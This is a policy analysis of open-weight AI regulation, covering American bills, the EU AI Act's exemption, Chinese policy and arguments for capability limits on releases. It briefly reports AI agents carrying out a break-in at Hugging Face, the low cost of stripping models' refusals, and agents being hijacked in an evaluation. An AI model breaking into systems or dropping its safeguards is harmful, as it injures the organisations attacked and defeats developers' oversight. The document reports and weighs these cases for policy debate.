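The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a bill by the Republican congressman Gabe Evans, would require the Commerce Department to promote American open models by identifying barriers to their use and working with companies to remove them. The department would also assess leading models from foreign adversaries for data security, censorship, safeguards against misuse and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and publish a comparison with American alternatives. Only models developed and released by Americans would qualify for support, according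 to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026).

The bill would require risk assessments only for foreign open-weight models, though the risks it lists apply just as well to American ones. It would not require American developers to test anything. The published comparisons could still be useful evidence about marginal risk.

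A House subcommittee approved the bill on 1 September, five days after Evans introduced it. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026) lists it as still in committee. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. The general idea has wider support than the bill. In November, House Republicans published a report on dependence on Chinese open-weight models and recommended building up American ones. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) found that recommendation better argued than the report's security warnings, which he called "a bit handwavy". In August, 60 percent of OpenRouter's American requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

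The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, is closer to the state laws. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish risk plans, report incidents and accept outside verification. Coverage depends on training compute, so publishing the weights would not in itself exempt a developer. The first version would have replaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline under which stricter state laws would survive, but the full text was still unavailable ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

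### The European Union's exemption and its limit

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. They are exempt from this if they publish the weights, together with information on the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. They still need a policy for complying with copyright law and a public summary of the training data. Most open-weight developers disclose little about their data, so the summary requires them to publish more than they usually do.

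The European Commission narrowed the exemption in its July 2025 guidelines. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it restricts companies with more than a certain number of users. Llama 2's licence would fail because of its user limit, and Kimi K3's probably would too because of its conditions for large businesses. DeepSeek-R1's MIT licence has no such conditions.

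The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, though a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can add smaller models. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model against attack, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model. The Commission has been able to fine companies for violations since August 2026.

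The lawmakers reasoned that openness makes a model more transparent, which justifies less paperwork, but doesn't make a dangerous model safe. They also considered early notice especially valuable for open releases, because the rules are harder to enforce afterwards. The Commission can ask a company to withdraw a model, but that doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded.

Two models show how the computing limit works:

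| | Llama 3.1 405B | Base model of DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used for each token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Operations (6 × parameters × tokens) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Presumed systemic risk | Yes | No |

DeepSeek's model has 671 billion parameters but uses only a small part of them for each token. R1's further training added to the total training compute, but probably not enough to triple it. Under this rule, Meta's model is presumed to pose systemic risk and R1 is not, although R1 was the stronger reasoner. Lawmakers like to use compute because it is easy to measure before release, but it is a poor substitute for testing what a model can do.

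The Commission's guidelines also address who is responsible for a modified model, the question that divided California. Someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider with their own duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of this, so regulators who want to prevent this misuse have to rely on what the original developer did before publication.

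The EU's AI Act sets the level of concern by whether a model's abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, including models that nobody can download. The voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, refers to public weights in one place. It exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable one is already available for download, for the same reason as the American export rule. The exemption covers only protection against theft, so developers must still assess other risks. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

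### China promotes open source and warns about it

China's cabinet, the State Council, made open source part of its "AI Plus" policy in August 2025. It called for support for open-source communities and for projects with international influence, and encouraged universities to count students' open-source contributions towards their degrees. The policy recognises and supports developers who publish their models, but doesn't oblige them to do so. According to GZERO Media, President Xi Jinping argued in July 2026 that China's more open approach was a fairer alternative to closed American models.

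China's binding rules mostly concern services. Under measures in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China must control its output, and many have to register with the internet regulator. The measures exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public. It is unclear whether posting weights on a foreign website counts as offering a service, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot also run chatbots in China, which must comply.

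TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, released the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework warns that flaws in a published base model can spread to everything others build on it, and that publishing the model makes it easier for criminals to train malicious versions. Western researchers describe both dangers in much the same way.

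TC260's framework is guidance and sets no capability level at which a developer should withhold weights. It also doesn't address whether a release adds anything to what is already public. That question matters more for China than for most countries because Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. A Chinese developer with a model like GLM-5.3 thus had official encouragement to publish it and a general warning about misuse, but no stated test for weighing one against the other.

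## Should there be a capability limit on open-weight release?

A capability limit would bar developers from publishing the weights of any model above a set level of dangerous ability. The case for one is stronger for biological weapons than for hacking, because defences against a new disease take years to build, while programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks. In either field, a limit would achieve little unless Chinese developers also kept to it. People disagree about whether a developer should have to pass a test before publishing, and about who should bear the burden of proof. Few have asked for a ban on all open-weight releases.

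The argument intensified in July 2026. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026).

### The case against a limit

On 24 July, a group of companies addressed the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026) to American policymakers. Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories that day. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on 2 August, and the August version on Microsoft's site lists about 270, including NVIDIA, Meta, Google and OpenAI.

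The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that altered copies are hard to trace. But they expect attackers to use advanced AI anyway, so they argue that defenders need "models with comparable capabilities". Closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and if only a few companies supply advanced AI, each becomes a single point of failure. They want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". A limit set before anyone has caused serious harm would not meet that standard, so they leave the burden of proof with those who want a limit.

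Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, promoted the letter in his first post on X and added that open models "enable sovereignty", meaning that organisations control the AI they depend on. Meta also signed, and in August Zuckerberg argued in an essay that concentrating AI in a few hands is the greater danger.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the main risk at present as "the consequences for innovation and liberty" if the government favours one kind of model over another. It acknowledges valid concerns about cybersecurity and about Chinese models in some infrastructure, but wants policymakers to address them for AI in general.

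### The case for a limit

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made an early case for limits in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that open release had usually done more good than harm, but argued that some models likely to appear soon could pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. They said developers should not release the weights of those models, at least at first. They also looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as giving outside researchers access without releasing the weights.

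Dario Amodei set out Anthropic's position on 27 July. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and rejected a ban on Chinese ones, because criminals are unlikely to be the legitimate American businesses that a ban would bind. He asked instead for mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. (Alignment here means whether the model reliably does what its developers intend.)

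Amodei did not explain what should happen to an open model that fails mandatory testing. Since the developer couldn't rely on filters or access controls, it would have to remove the dangerous ability or keep the weights private. Mandatory testing with consequences would therefore act as a capability limit on open release, even though the same tests would apply to closed models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can let anyone publish any model they like and also deal with catastrophic risks.

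Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a less clear supporter of limits. In *The Defender's Window*, published on 16 August, he explained that OpenAI had begun giving its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, and that open-weight models had since come within a few months of the best closed ones. He urged companies to repair their systems quickly for this reason, but did not ask for a legal limit on anyone's weights. OpenAI's cybersecurity plan rejects both unrestricted release and confining the strongest cyber capabilities to a few selected organisations. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Brockman and Altman proposed in November that AI companies agree to limit how capable any model becomes, whether or not its weights are public.

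### What each company stands to gain

Forlini and the Hindustan Times opinion article *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* both doubt that principle explains much of this. The table draws on both sources.

| Company | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Against restrictions | Sells chips to everyone who runs open models, while its largest closed-model customers develop their own chips |
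| Meta | Against restrictions | Free models undercut its rivals at little cost to its advertising business |
| Replit, a programming service | Against a ban on Chinese models | Builds on other companies' models and wants them cheap |
| OpenAI | Signed the letter but restricts its own cyber capabilities | Sells closed models and wants to keep the government from deciding what it may offer |
| Anthropic | Against a ban, for mandatory tests | Sells only closed models; tests and chip controls favour companies that already have computing power |

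OpenAI's signature is the hardest to interpret because, two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, suspected regulatory capture, in which large companies support safety rules that keep smaller ones out. OpenAI and Google had signed by the end of the week, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American laboratory to refuse, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Since OpenAI and Google earn their money from closed models, their support for open ones is somewhat more credible than NVIDIA's, but the letter doesn't commit them to publishing any.

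Brockman also had commercial interests. His post recommends OpenAI's security tools, though it tells readers to also consider competitors' tools, and the company was preparing to list its shares, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. His arguments could still be right, but these interests are a reason to check them.

### Does access help defenders more than attackers?

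The best-known defensive use of an open-weight model is Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. (Cato wrongly names Claude as the attacker.) The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* recounts how Hugging Face's staff, blocked by closed models' safeguards, completed the investigation with GLM-5.2 on their own servers.

Hugging Face could not have got this benefit from a supplier that refused, but the case supports a narrower claim than the letter's. GLM-5.2 was well behind the best American models on long simulated attacks, yet it was good enough to investigate an attack, so defenders didn't need a model as capable as the attackers', at least for this task. Hugging Face could still have used GLM-5.2 under a limit set above that model's level.

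Better access to closed models might also have solved the problem. Brockman advises companies to apply in advance for a version of OpenAI's model that approved teams can use to investigate incidents. A company that hasn't done so would have to apply in the middle of an attack. Using the model also requires the victim to trust OpenAI with evidence of the attack, and in this case OpenAI's own agents had carried it out.

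Attackers also use open models. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test, but it doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without the model.

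Brockman thinks AI may eventually favour defenders, because it can find and repair old flaws and write safer code. He asked a publicly available OpenAI model to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and spent about an hour fixing them. The site was simple, though, and he could approve every change immediately. The model was also closed-weight, so the example shows that AI helps defenders but not that they need the weights.

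To test how open models affect cybersecurity, researchers could give security teams the same break-in to investigate, some with an open model and others with a closed one under vetted access, and compare how long each team takes. They could also measure how much the open model speeds up attackers once someone has removed its refusals. Neither experiment would show how quickly real organisations install fixes after a strong model becomes public, so researchers would have to track that too.

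In biology, by contrast, Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. If he is right about the attack, giving everyone the same model would not help defenders in time.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who calls himself neutral, gives a reason to wait before setting a limit. He expects AI to make biological attacks twice as harmful before it makes them a thousand times as harmful, so a small attack would probably come first and governments would then act. He also points out that most bioterrorists are incompetent. In Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state actors, the median death toll is zero.

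Alexander acknowledges that such attacks may be too rare to give a warning. As a hypothetical example, suppose people attempt one AI-assisted attack every two years on average, and models take one year to go from slightly to extremely helpful. If attempts come at random, the chance that nobody makes one during that year is about 61 percent (e^−0.5). His argument therefore depends heavily on the rate of attempts. He replies that better tools would probably encourage more attempts and that hacking alone may alarm governments enough. Even if governments then imposed a ban, it could only stop future releases.

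### Can a national limit work when the leading open models are foreign?

For now, if Congress set a capability limit above the level of the best Chinese open models, it would stop almost no American releases. A lower limit would force American developers to withhold models while stronger Chinese ones stayed online, which would hurt honest users more than criminals.

Governments can control hosted models much more easily than open-weight ones. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide. Khawam uses the episode in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) to introduce his argument that export controls work only at the right chokepoints.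 Amodei's preferred chokepoint is the supply of advanced chips. Restricting it would slow the training of future Chinese models but wouldn't affect those already published.

A limit set by Congress might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system.

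Ding and Anderson's November 2026 report weakens the argument that Chinese developers would ignore any limit. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October, China's commerce ministry had proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also restrict the use abroad of models that officials consider "world-leading".

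This is the best sign so far that a limit need not be purely American, but it is early. The ministry may change its draft, and the effect on open models depends on whether the ministry treats posting weights online as an export. Alibaba also had a commercial reason to withhold its best model, as it had done with Qwen3-Max in 2025. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks hacking in Asia, thinks Beijing increasingly regards these capabilities as strategic assets. If he is right, the government might keep dangerous models in China without agreeing to any shared test.

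Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global and would need the Chinese Communist Party's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because they would harm China too. The wording of the final Chinese rule would show whether he is too hopeful, as would whether DeepSeek or Z.ai withholds a model that its competitors would willingly release. Partial compliance would delay access but not prevent it.

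### Is concentration of power the larger danger?

Anthropic's customers lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June because of a government's letter to the company. No government could have cut them off that way from a model they had already downloaded. The Hindustan Times article argues that open weights likewise free countries from dependence on a foreign supplier. Alexander considers open weights the only way for users to truly own an AI.

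Open weights also put pressure on prices. Michele Catasta, Replit's president, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" on an industry whose customers spend heavily. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

But publishing weights spreads the use of a model much more than the ability to make one. Alexander notes that people with open weights can run a model but can't improve on it the way a leading lab can, because that takes enormous computing power. Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will secretly train a superior model and give it only to its army and security services. Open release doesn't stop that, although it might leave other countries less far behind.

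A limit could also leave most of the competition intact if it covered only the most dangerous models, because many businesses don't need the strongest one. This argument is good at first but would weaken if the limit stayed fixed while closed models kept improving, because the gap between what the public could run and what a few companies could run would grow every year. A limit on particular skills, such as building exploits, would avoid much of this, since developers could keep publishing better general models if they removed those skills first. Tencent seems to have tried something like this with Hy4, though Xiaojian Li of the safety company Fangcun AI told Ding and Anderson that no current method removes the risk completely.

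Economists could measure some of what is at stake, for example by comparing prices before and after a strong open release, or by counting the businesses that could switch suppliers within a week. The remaining disagreement is about values. Someone who most fears a pandemic and someone who most fears a handful of companies controlling AI could accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether to set a limit.

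### Publishing once defences are ready

Instead of observing a permanent limit, developers could give a dangerous model to defenders first and publish its weights later. The signatories of an August letter on OpenAI's website asked AI companies to provide defenders with access, funding and training, especially defenders with few resources who protect critical infrastructure. They did not propose publishing weights afterwards, but such early access would be the first step in a delayed release.

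The second step would be a condition for release. Z.ai set a release date about two weeks after announcing GLM-5.3. A condition based on fixes would suit the purpose better. Suppose a model finds 1,000 serious flaws, maintainers fix 50 a week, and the developer promises to release the model once 900 are fixed. Release would then take 18 weeks. A two-week delay would allow only 100 fixes. Somebody would also have to check that users had installed the fixes.

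Delaying release until a condition is met is best suited to hacking capabilities, and works only while no competitor releases an equivalent model. In biology, the condition might take years to meet, so the delay would amount to a ban for the model's useful life.

### Vetted downloads and tiers

*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, proposes a tiered scheme. Most models would stay freely downloadable. For a model above the safety threshold that still offers clear scientific benefits, only researchers with checked credentials could download the weights, under security rules like those of the UK Biobank, which shares health data with approved scientists. Others could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. The paper accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

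Vetted download is the weakest part of the scheme, because a single leak could let anyone get the weights. If each approved user had a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak would be 18 percent with 200 users and 63 percent with 1,000. These numbers are invented too, but LLaMA did leak about a week after Meta opened applications. A leak from the Biobank would harm the people in the leaked records, while a leak of weights would give every attacker the model. Sandboxes avoid this risk, but they don't suit users who must keep their data on their own machines.

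Government testing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute would develop the thresholds and the tests, with help from specialists in fields like biology. Developers would then have to show, in a structured argument backed by evidence, that a release meets the safety standard, which reverses the burden of proof in the July letter.

Özcan and colleagues show why common thresholds would help. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek freely published an update of R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison is loose, since a high general score doesn't prove skill with weapons. Common thresholds could have prevented this inconsistency only if DeepSeek had adopted them, and Özcan and colleagues leave others to set them.

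### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, wants more American open-weight releases and proposes offering companies legal protection in exchange. Leading AI companies have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation without being accused of forming a cartel. Under the institute's proposal, a company that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

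The schedule matters because businesses can't plan around one-off releases. The institute also argues that American models would be safer for users. It cites a 2025 CAISI evaluation in which agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on leading American ones. The American models in that comparison were closed, but OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model.

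Unlike the other proposals, this one gives developers a reason to take part. It also contains a capability limit, because a model that failed the evaluation would stay private. But it would bind only American companies that wanted the protection, and those companies might value legal cooperation less than keeping their models closed. Letting the largest companies cooperate could also increase the concentration of power that open releases are meant to reduce.

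The institute admits that a suitable model would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the company's intellectual property. It believes such models exist within a narrow range, but Chinese releases could eliminate that range. Each stronger Chinese model raises the standard an American one has to beat, while the upper limit set by the risk evaluation stays fixed. If a Chinese developer published a model whose dangerous abilities exceeded that limit, American companies might have no model that was both safe enough to pass and good enough to compete. Evaluators would then have to choose between relaxing the limit and letting the schedule lapse.
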